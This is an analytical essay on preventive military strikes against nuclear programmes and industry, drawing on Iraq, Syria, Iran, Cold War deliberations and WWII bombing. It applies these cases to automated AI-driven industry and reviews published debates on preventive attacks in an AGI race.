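The IAEA's main concern was uranium that Iran had already enriched. When the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. By the agency's measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to the roughly 90 percent that weapons normally use. A few trucks could have carried it away. Before the strikes, the agency knew how much there was and where Iran kept it. Iran stopped cooperating with the agency in July, and although inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, the agency reported in November that it still had not been able to verify what had happened to the uranium.

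During the June 2025 war, a comment published by the Belfer Center warned that it might be the start of a sustained campaign. In October, *Israel and Iran on the Brink* (Geranmayeh, 2025) described both sides as bracing for more fighting. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight and a half months after the first strikes. According to CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, the attacks were widespread, hit military, naval and nuclear infrastructure, and killed many of Iran's senior leaders.

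A second war so soon suggests that neither attacker believed the first had solved the problem, though this is not clear proof, because the 2026 attacks had much wider aims than delaying a bomb. They also show how one preventive strike can lead to a series. Israel needed only one raid against Iraq's reactor and one against Syria's, but a country with trained people and spare equipment can start again after each attack, so its enemies have to keep watching and be ready to strike again.

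Satellite images can show which of Iran's buildings the bombs wrecked, but the length of the delay depends mostly on where the enriched uranium is and how many centrifuges Iran kept in storage, which the images cannot show. Braut-Hegghammer expected an attack to speed up work on a bomb in a country that, like Iran, already knew how to make the material but whose leaders had not agreed to build one. It is too soon to know whether the attack on Iran had that effect, and outsiders took ten years to find out whether the attack on Iraq had.

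### Strikes that governments considered and rejected

Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes more often than they have done it. The Soviet Union after 1945 and China in the early 1960s are the two most important cases for a contest between great powers, because both were large countries that their rivals expected to become much stronger.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, and it stayed far ahead of the Soviet Union for several years after that. Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those who urged it to use this advantage, according to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*. The article quotes George Lincoln, an American military planner, who thought striking first might be desirable but "it is not politically feasible under our system". President Truman also publicly rejected preventive war, calling it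 a weapon of dictators in September 1950, shortly after his navy secretary had suggested starting a war to bring about peace.

The United States also had military reasons not to strike first. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not permanently, and would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. The policy paper NSC-68, which Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly for this reason and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

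The United States did not know how much time it had before the Soviet Union built a nuclear bomb. American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, but the first Soviet test came about four years earlier, in 1949. Some officers still wanted to force a confrontation in 1954, before the Soviet Union had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. The Army's chief of staff objected on moral grounds, and at the end of that year the Eisenhower administration formally ruled out preventive war.

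President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann describes options that included sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using small nuclear weapons against the plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

In 1964 a State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have every reason not to use them. An attack might also miss undiscovered plants, and would make the United States look like the aggressor. That September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked strike, and China tested one on 16 October.

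The doubts about finding every plant were reasonable. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but fallout from the test showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium. An attack aimed mainly at the suspected plutonium plants might not have prevented the test.

Other governments came closer to attacking. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor, and its defense secretary, William Perry, later said that it had been prepared to risk a war. An American general warned that if the United States attacked, the North Koreans "will be coming south". The two governments instead made a deal that held for about eight years.

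### What the counts of attacks show

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In its statistical analysis, states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they had fought a violent conflict with the other country, when that country's government was highly authoritarian, and when the two had opposed foreign policies.

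Other researchers reran the data and code from the published version of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) and obtained the same result for violent conflict. This confirms the arithmetic, but the list of cases may still be incomplete because governments have good reason to keep quiet about attacks they planned and abandoned.

More surprisingly, the study found that neither the risk of military retaliation nor the fear of condemnation seems to deter attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the recorded reasons for not attacking China, North Korea and Kahuta. The discrepancy may be partly because the study counts a government as having considered an attack even if it dropped the idea for fear of the consequences. More importantly for a rivalry between nuclear powers, the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation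 applies only to conventional retaliation.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 and compared those made in peacetime with those made during a war. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks did worse, because many missed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, the United States and its allies controlled the skies over Iraq but left some nuclear plants untouched, including some they did not know existed.

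The peacetime group consists of Iraq and Syria, which are too few cases to estimate how long a strike usually delays a programme. The study's other main conclusion is better supported. Attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, when it had little to lose and few places to hide it. But an attack at that stage is also the hardest to defend under international law, because the threat is least imminent. Fuhrmann and Kreps write elsewhere that striking early can also have an indirect benefit, because foreign suppliers may refuse to help again, as France did after 1981.

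In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) used their results to argue in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, mainly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. This reason had weakened by the time Israel attacked in June 2025, because Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other's territory in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also argued that an attack would achieve little, because Iran had many sites, might have secret ones, and had the people to rebuild. They predicted much the same doubts that people now have about what the June 2025 attack achieved.

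### What made these targets attackable

| Target | Main sites known to the attacker | Dependence on foreign help | How the owner could hit back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One | Heavy | Weakly, and already at war with Iran | Reactor lost, larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | One | Heavy | With missiles, which it held back | No known rebuilding |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Several, one inside a mountain | Slight | With missiles and allied militias | Severe damage, length of delay uncertain |
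| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Few | Slight | By invading western Europe; with nuclear weapons after 1949 | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | Several, with gaps | Slight after Soviet advisers left in 1960 | By widening a war in Asia | No attack |

Israel could stop work in Iraq and Syria by hitting one building in each. Fuhrmann calls such a site a chokepoint. The clearest example comes from the Second World War. German scientists had designed their reactor to use heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, and the only plant supplying it was in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs damaged it the next year, Allied bombers then set production back by some months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany. The Allies did not have to find Germany's laboratories, because they could do little without the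 water.

Bomb programmes have chokepoints because they need things that few people can make. Iraq and Syria could not build a reactor without foreign help, and a supplier could decline to replace one that was destroyed. Iran could make its own centrifuges, so its attackers had no single object to destroy and no supplier to pressure. They also killed scientists, presumably because bombing buildings could not remove the programme's knowledge.

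The states attacked were also much weaker than their attackers, at least in the air. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria had too little air power to respond to Israel in 2007. *Unfair fights* similarly finds that conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising rival. The United States also had a large lead over the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, but it could not protect its allies in Europe from the Soviet army, and it did not attack the Soviet programme.

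Most importantly, Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities while the two armies were fighting on their border. It did not attack, even though China's arsenal was small and the Soviet Union could have destroyed most of it. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann's survey was by Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War but landed none near it.

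## Whether a strike could stop an industry that rebuilds itself

In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar, and Syria probably could not have replaced it without foreign help. An automated industry that lost half its factories could use the other half to make replacements. The time an attacker gained would depend on how fast the surviving factories multiplied and on whether the attack had destroyed anything they could not make.

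### How long the damage would last

As a simple illustration, suppose that an industry's capacity doubles every *T* years and a strike destroys a share *f* of it. The surviving share, 1 − *f*, keeps doubling at the same pace, so the industry regains its old size after

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) years

The logarithm counts the doublings needed to make up the loss. With doubling times of one and two years, roughly the range of estimates for a fully automated economy, the delays are:

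| Share destroyed | Doublings lost | Delay if capacity doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 75% | 2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

Each extra year of delay is harder for the attacker to gain. Raising the damage from 50 to 75 percent sets the industry back one more doubling, and so does raising it from 98 to 99 percent. An attacker could hardly destroy 99 percent of a large country's industry without using nuclear weapons.

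The illustration assumes that the strike hits every kind of plant equally and leaves the industry's knowledge intact. The countries that attacked Iran bombed buildings and killed nuclear scientists, but an automated industry's skills would be software, and its owners could keep copies in many places.

Even a delay that looks too short to justify a war can permanently end a state's industrial lead if both sides keep growing at the same rate. Suppose a two-year head start has made the rising state's industry four times as large as its rival's, and both now double every year. A strike that destroys three-quarters of the rising state's capacity makes them equal. Two years later, the rising state is back to its old size, but its rival has also grown fourfold, so they are still equal.

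A single strike works only if the attacker's own industry has started to double. If the attacker's industry is still growing at 3 percent a year, the rival regains its fourfold lead in a little over two years. A strike would therefore help least a state with no prospect of automating its industry, even though that state might have the most to fear from its rival.

### Early attack and retaliation

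A given share of an industry is easier to destroy while the industry is small. If a rising state has 100 plants and the number doubles every year, an attack that destroys 75 of them sets it back two years. If the attacker waits five years, the state will have 3,200 plants, and losing 75 will set it back less than two weeks. Its air defences will probably have grown as well.

A strike can also come too early. In the first year or two, the automated plants would be a small part of a much larger ordinary industry, which could soon replace them. The attacker would have started a war to destroy a few buildings, and the rising state would know to protect the next ones.

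Retaliation could cancel whatever the attacker gained. If the attacker destroys a share *f* of its rival's industry and the rival destroys a share *r* of the attacker's, the ratio of the rival's industry to the attacker's changes by a factor of (1 − *f*)/(1 − *r*). An attacker that destroys three-quarters of its rival's factories and loses three-quarters of its own is still behind by the same ratio, and both have lost ground to every country that stayed out. The attacker may even fare worse than its rival. If its factories take two years to double and its rival's take one, the attacker needs twice as long to repair the same proportional damage.

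The victim could retaliate this way without nuclear weapons. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones damaged data centres in the Gulf that belonged to Amazon, an American company.

### When one missing part stops everything

An attacker might do better by destroying a chokepoint. Suppose every robot needs a part from one plant, and replacing the plant takes 18 months. Destroying that plant alone would stop the rising state from making robots for that long. If its industry doubles every year, the delay is about as bad as losing 65 percent of all its factories. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because other plants could keep making the rest of each robot and finish assembly quickly once the missing part arrived.

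The strike delays the industry only from the time its stocks and substitutes run out until it replaces what was destroyed. If the rising state has enough parts to last six months, the 18-month gap shrinks to a year. If engineers can redesign the robot to use a different part, the gap may shrink to almost nothing.

Advanced chips seem to be the most obvious chokepoint because a chip factory costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build, a batch of chips spends months in production, and the most advanced factories depend on machines from ASML. But a warehouse can hold a very large supply of chips, and chips are not used up like fuel. If new chips stopped arriving, the industry would stop growing, but its existing robots and data centres would keep working.

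Losing grid equipment would do more immediate harm, because a factory produces nothing without electricity. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and utilities have recently waited two years or more for them. Large transformers are also harder to store and move than chips because they are heavier.

Machine tools are less promising as a chokepoint. Binder expects them to be in short supply at the start of an industrial explosion, so losing them then would slow it down. But many companies in several countries make them, and machine tools can make parts for other machine tools.

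Today's waiting times may be a poor guide to how long an automated industry would take to replace equipment destroyed in a strike. Part of the wait comes from order backlogs or shortages of skilled workers, and AGI could reduce both. AGI would have less effect on steps that take a fixed time for physical reasons, such as drying a transformer's insulation.

### What bombing did to German industry

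The best evidence on attacks against a large industrial economy comes from the Second World War. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945) drew on interviews with surviving leaders, records that survey staff found, and inspections of several hundred German plants, towns and areas.

American planners thought they had found a chokepoint in ball bearings. Almost every machine with moving parts needs them, and about half of Germany's came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. A raid in August 1943 cut production there to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. A second raid in October also did severe damage, but 62 of the 228 bombers did not return, and the Americans did not attack the town again for four months. Germany used the time to spread out production, draw on its stocks and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing. Production was back to its old level by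 autumn 1944, and the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

The raids may have come close to succeeding, since some factories were sending motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to collect bearings by the case. But they did less damage than it seemed from the air, because machines survived much better than the buildings around them. According to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, American commanders overestimated the lost production because they could see so much wreckage.

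By contrast, heavy attacks on Germany's synthetic oil plants, which made nearly all its aviation fuel, cut their output from 316,000 tons a month in early 1944 to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and new underground plants. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, and it restarted two days after a later one. But bombers attacked Leuna 22 times over a year, and the plant averaged 9 percent of its capacity. They dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, more than had fallen on the ball-bearing industry.

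Oil plants were too large and complex to break up and move, and Germany had so little fuel in reserve that it used up its stocks within about six months. The same plants also supplied much of the nitrogen and methanol for explosives, so by the end of the war Germany was filling some shells partly with rock salt. Allied bombers could keep attacking the plants only because the German air force could no longer stop them.

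The Survey concluded that no indispensable industry stayed out of action after a single attack. The formula suggests that to keep an industry that doubles every year from growing, an attacker would have to destroy roughly 5.6 percent of its capacity every month, or half of it once a year.

German arms output grew for most of the bombing campaign. The statistician Rolf Wagenführ's monthly index, which the German appendix *Anhang* reprints, rose from 103 in January 1942 to 226 in June 1943, doubling about every 15 months. It stayed almost flat until February 1944, then rose to a peak of 322 in July. At the earlier pace, output would have reached that peak about five months sooner. Bombing may have caused some of this delay, but German industry had been growing mainly by using its plants and workers more fully, which could not have continued indefinitely.

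By January 1945 the index had fallen to 227. The Survey attributes the final collapse mainly to attacks on railways and canals. Germany loaded about 900,000 railway wagons a week in August 1944 and 214,000 in early March 1945, by which time many places had no coal. Bombers mostly left the power stations alone because planners thought the grid could easily move electricity between regions. The Survey found that it could not, and that losing 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 percent of Germany's generating capacity.

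Modern weapons would probably do better against individual buildings than those of the Second World War, when only about 20 percent of American bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. But the Allies had years to learn which industries mattered, and their enemy had no nuclear weapons.

### Refineries, power stations and data centres

Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries show how spare capacity can offset damage for a while. In 2025 Ukrainian drones put about 20 percent of Russia's refining capacity out of action, but output fell by only 3 to 6 percent, according to Reuters figures in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine's Strikes Take 20% of Russia's Oil Refining Offline*. Russia had idle refining units it could use instead, and it generally repaired damaged ones within weeks.

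That reserve was much less help in November 2026. Russia can refine about 930,000 tonnes of crude oil a day and was refining just over 700,000 at the end of October, so about a quarter of its capacity was idle. Reuters estimated in *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* (The Jerusalem Post) that the refineries hit since then could process 500,000 tonnes a day. Losing them would leave 430,000 tonnes, and refining had fallen to around 400,000 by 18 November. Once an industry has used up its spare capacity, further damage reduces output directly.

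The November average was much higher, at more than 500,000 tonnes a day, only 5 to 10 percent below September and October. This implies that refining had been well below 700,000 tonnes a day for much of those two months and recovered quickly when Ukrainian attacks eased for about two weeks in October.

Reports disagree about how quickly Russia can repair its oil refineries after Ukrainian strikes. Aris (2026), in *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart*, describes a predictable cycle in which Russia can repair much of the damage fairly quickly, because drones do less harm than ballistic missiles. Pitsuriak, in *FT*, cites a Financial Times analysis of satellite images that found slower repairs at some large plants, a few of which had not fully recovered after a year. Both can be true if crews fix the simpler damage first. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests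 that the refineries can survive any single strike but find it harder to recover after each one.

Damage to Ukraine's electricity supply has lasted longer. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that a Russian attack on 13 October 2026 seriously damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. *Ukraine Needs At Least One Year to Repair High-Capacity Power Plants* (Sputnik, 2026) reports a US Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that repairing Ukraine's large damaged power stations would take at least a year. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in exaggerating the damage, but *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a similar account. It also cites the head of the energy company DTEK, who noted that attacks on power lines and substations can cut off customers even when the power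 stations are running.

Russia often attacks Ukraine's power grid again before repairs are finished, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*. Yet after more than four years of war the grid still works, though Ukraine has to ration electricity through planned blackouts. An automated industry could also ration power, but doing so would slow its growth.

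The attacks on Amazon's data centres are a closer match for an industry run by AI. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Amazon told customers that the strikes had damaged buildings and cut power, and that firefighting had caused water damage (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Two months later the company still could not run customers' software normally in either region. Full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

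Cloud companies keep copies of data and software at several sites so that one can take over when another fails. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this backup failed in the Gulf because the attacks damaged several sites at once. If a country's robots depended on a few large data centres for their instructions, the same kind of attack could leave undamaged factories idle. Robots with enough computing power on board would be less vulnerable.

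The refinery campaign also shows that a nuclear-armed state may tolerate a good deal of damage to its industry. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has bombed Russian industry for years, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response. But a nuclear-armed state might respond differently to a surprise attack by another nuclear power meant to end its rise.

### What protection would cost

Germany survived the early attacks partly because its aircraft industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed, since most factories ran only one shift a day. An industry growing at the maximum rate Binder calculates would have no idle machines and no stocks beyond what production required, so it would have to grow more slowly to become as resilient as Germany was.

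Binder's single-industry formula can show roughly how much. In the earlier example, each dollar of yearly output leaves 45 cents for new machines and takes 65 cents' worth of machines to produce, so the industry doubles in a year. The costs of protection below are assumptions chosen only to compare their effects:

| Protection | Doubling time (years) | Size after five years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
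| None | 1.00 | 32 |
| Half a year's stock of critical parts, which cost 2 cents per dollar of output | 1.02 | 30 |
| A spare set of plants for those parts, adding 2% to the cost of all plants | 1.02 | 30 |
| Dispersal that raises the cost of materials and transport by a tenth | 1.13 | 22 |
| Hardening that raises the cost of all plants by a fifth | 1.20 | 18 |
| Air defence that takes a fifth of what would go into new machines | 1.25 | 16 |
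| A quarter of all machines kept idle | 1.33 | 13 |
| Half a year's stock of all materials | 1.39 | 12 |

Hardening adds a small cost to each plant, but the effect compounds as the industry grows. An industry that hardened all its plants would be 44 percent smaller after five years than one that hardened none. A rival could therefore gain a good deal from the threat of attack alone. Protecting only the chokepoints would cost far less, but the rising state would have to know what they were.

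Spare parts are probably the best value. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* that Russia is stockpiling equipment and mobile generators in case its power stations fail. But a stockpile soon becomes too small for a fast-growing industry. If output doubles in a year, parts that would have lasted six months will last only three.

Dispersal makes each site less important, but moving factories disrupts production and strains transport. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) estimates that bombing reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a period in which Germany reported making 53,000. About half of the loss came from dispersal and the inefficiency it caused. But the report judges that Germany would probably have lost at least as much production without dispersal.

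Dispersal also hid the industry. American and British intelligence lost track of many plants and predicted that Germany would make 22,440 aircraft in 1944. It made 39,807. But when the railways failed, the scattered plants could no longer ship parts to one another.

It helps to disperse factories before an attack. Japan did not start moving its aircraft engine plants until they were being bombed, and the tunnels, roads and power connections for the new sites were not ready. By July 1945 engine production had fallen to a quarter of its 1944 peak, although a shortage of special steel also contributed. A country building a new industry from scratch could disperse it from the start at much lower cost.

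Hardening seems to work better for stockpiles than for factories. Japan kept 97 percent of its guns, shells and other military supplies in dispersed or underground stores that bombing could not reach. Germany tried to move production underground too, but only managed to move a small part of its war industry. To stay underground, an industry that doubled every year would have to dig as much new space each year as in all previous years combined. Even much simpler protection takes time. In September 2026 Ukraine had completed only 47 percent of its plans for protecting heat, water and power supplies, according to *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026).

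Air defence can protect many plants at once, but it takes resources from the same industries that make machines. A German witness questioned in 1945 said that anti-aircraft guns made up about 30 percent of all guns produced in 1944, and that radar and signals equipment for air defence took up half or more of the electrical industry's arms capacity (interview reprinted in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany*, 2022). The attacker can also switch to a poorly defended plant faster than the defender can move its defences. Russian refineries have put up cheap nets against drones, but the nets would not stop a missile.

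A rising state could also rely on allies to make some of its critical parts. Their factories would be safe unless the attacker was willing to widen the war, and the rising state would not have to pay for a second set of plants. But it would have to share the technology that gave it its lead, and an ally could refuse to sell. An enemy might also cut the supply route. Japan's refineries ran out of oil and its steel mills ran short of ore because ships could no longer get through, so much of the later bombing destroyed plants that were already idle.

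## How analysts rate the danger of attack over advanced AI

Most published analysis of preventive strikes and AI concerns attacks on the data centres, laboratories and researchers that might produce AGI, rather than on the automated factories that might follow. Much of the reasoning also applies to factories. But the most advanced AI work takes place in a fairly small number of very large data centres, and a breakthrough there might come within months. An automated industry would have thousands of plants and would need years to outgrow its rivals.

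### Why war looks unlikely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states might go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They considered three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

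The American research organisation RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It reaches the same conclusions, but compares the two motives for preventive attacks in general, whereas the working paper compared them for preventive war. The wider term makes sense because a state can sabotage a computer system without starting a war.

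According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, the revised version judges the danger by four variables. They apply to the two kinds of target roughly as follows:

| What raises the danger | AI development | Automated industry |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders expect a large, fast and lasting power shift | Possibly within months, if AI speeds up AI research | Years of construction, then perhaps yearly doubling |
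| An attack would work | Fewer large sites, but software is easy to copy | Many sites, unless they share a chokepoint |
| An attack would cost the attacker little | Sabotage may be deniable, bombing is not | Similar, but a useful delay takes more attacks |
| Leaders think conflict is inevitable | Depends mostly on politics | Depends mostly on politics |

The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war, which is also the fear in Fearon's model.

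According to the revised version, the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI "will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the leading state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up. Automated factories could make explosive growth much easier to believe in. A government has to take AGI's economic effects largely on trust until they arrive, but it could see in trade statistics that a rival had doubled its robot output two years in a row.

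The finding about monopolies is less obvious. One likely reason for it is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

A leader in automated industry might have less to fear from a follower. In the earlier illustration, a leader with four times its follower's capacity keeps a 0.80 chance of winning once both double their capacity every year. Its relative power isn't declining, so it has no preventive motive in Powell's sense. It could still attack out of ambition, since stopping the follower's growth for three years would raise its advantage from fourfold to 32-fold.

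The leader in automated industry might strike first, out of fear, if the follower grew faster by copying the leader's machines. If the follower doubled every eight months, the leader's chance of winning would drop to 0.67 after two years and 0.50 after four. Under Powell's condition, a loss of that size over four years makes attack worthwhile if war would destroy less than about 23 percent of what is at stake.

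### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think preventive attacks on AI projects are much more likely than Burdette and Demelash do, and want governments to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place the three men's estimate at the high end of those published and Burdette and Demelash's at the low end.

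Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers every country if it loses control of the technology and could dominate the others if it keeps control. They conclude that its rivals have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and that a government that knows this will not dare to make an open bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive the retaliation.

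Sabotage might begin with hidden interference in an AI model's training and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. To keep small attacks from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities. They claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the argument in TIME, says only that it will probably become the normal state of affairs.

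Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, responded for RAND that same month. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has since restated their main objections:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, so the threat isn't believable.
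- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
- A state might reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, and then be able to prevent the attack.
- Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr adds that MAIM misreads the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. MAIM also works only if states can see how far their rivals have got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

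In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the act of aggression, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They may be right about who would be to blame, but a justified attack can still fail or start a war.

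Delaney has better answers to the lack of a clear threshold. NATO countries haven't said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian jet, but the possibility makes Russia more careful. A state could also start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits were while there was still time to negotiate.

Delaney is also one of the few writers to estimate probabilities. He considers a case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. He gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance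 that China would delay American AI this way and the United States would back down.

Delaney's 25 percent is his estimate of the chance that MAIM would slow AI down, not the chance of war. His figures also imply about a 17 percent chance that China would attack effectively and the United States would refuse to give way. This is much more alarming than Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, although Delaney counts cyberattacks, which might never lead to fighting. His figures are also personal guesses, and small changes to them have a large combined effect. Raising each by ten points would increase the 25 percent to 39, and lowering each by ten would reduce it to 15.

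Threatening factories in the same way would be harder in some respects. To delay an industry that doubles every year by six months, an attacker would have to destroy about 29 percent of its capacity, and no single factory would be an obvious reason to act. But because building takes years, a state could not rush to finish an industrial explosion before its rivals attacked, as it might with a training run. Both sides would have more time for warnings and less need to be ready to strike at short notice.

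A government worried about a rival's automated factories might attack its AI development instead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI chips as a possible "currency of economic power", because AI agents in effect turn capital into labour. If robots cannot replace workers without AGI, delaying AGI also delays the industrial explosion, and an attacker has far fewer buildings to hit. The opportunity to cause this delay largely disappears once the software exists and its owners have stored copies. Fear of automated industry could therefore lead to an attack before anyone had built much of it.

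### What leaders believe

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller distinguishes what AGI could do from what leaders expect it to do. Only the expectation affects a decision to attack. Fearon may be right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country whose rival had AGI, but a government that doubted this might strike anyway.

Patell and Guest call the extreme version of the fear "trampling", in which the United States uses overwhelming power to threaten another country's survival. They are not at all sure that AI could give anyone such power, but they argue that a government that feared for its survival might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid being trampled.

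Private ownership might not calm that fear. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers consistently treated AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Writers who saw a game-playing program that way would be unlikely to see a privately owned network of robot factories as harmless.

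*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a little evidence on how officials and experts might reason in a crisis, from six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president. The participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government help. Participants who thought AGI would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even though these would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with China.

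Six runs of the exercise are enough to show that people given the same facts disagreed because they held different beliefs about the technology. The runs cannot be used to estimate how often real leaders would attack, because participants in an exercise risk nothing by being bold, and favouring an aggressive response is very different from ordering a strike.

Mazarr thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government now sees the contest as one it might suddenly lose. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. Mueller suggests China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then use the technology better than the Americans do. China's many factory robots would make this strategy more attractive, and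 the strategy would give China a reason to steal American research rather than destroy it.

These beliefs could change. Clark points out that experts who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, but he admits that the American government has little influence over what gets claimed. AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims because these attract investors. Industrial forecasts could alarm a rival in the same way. For example, if an American company promised its shareholders that its robots would double national output every year, Chinese planners would also see that promise.

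Keeping quiet about a possible industrial explosion also has dangers, because a government that has not thought about one before it starts would have to decide what to do during the years when an attack looked most useful. It seems better to tell leaders about the uncertainty as well as the possibility. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that overwhelming power is achievable, that the United States will achieve it, and that the United States would then use that power to trample others. If the rival puts these chances at 60, 50 and 40 percent, each conditional on the ones before, it sees a 12 percent chance of being trampled, which might be too low to justify a war.

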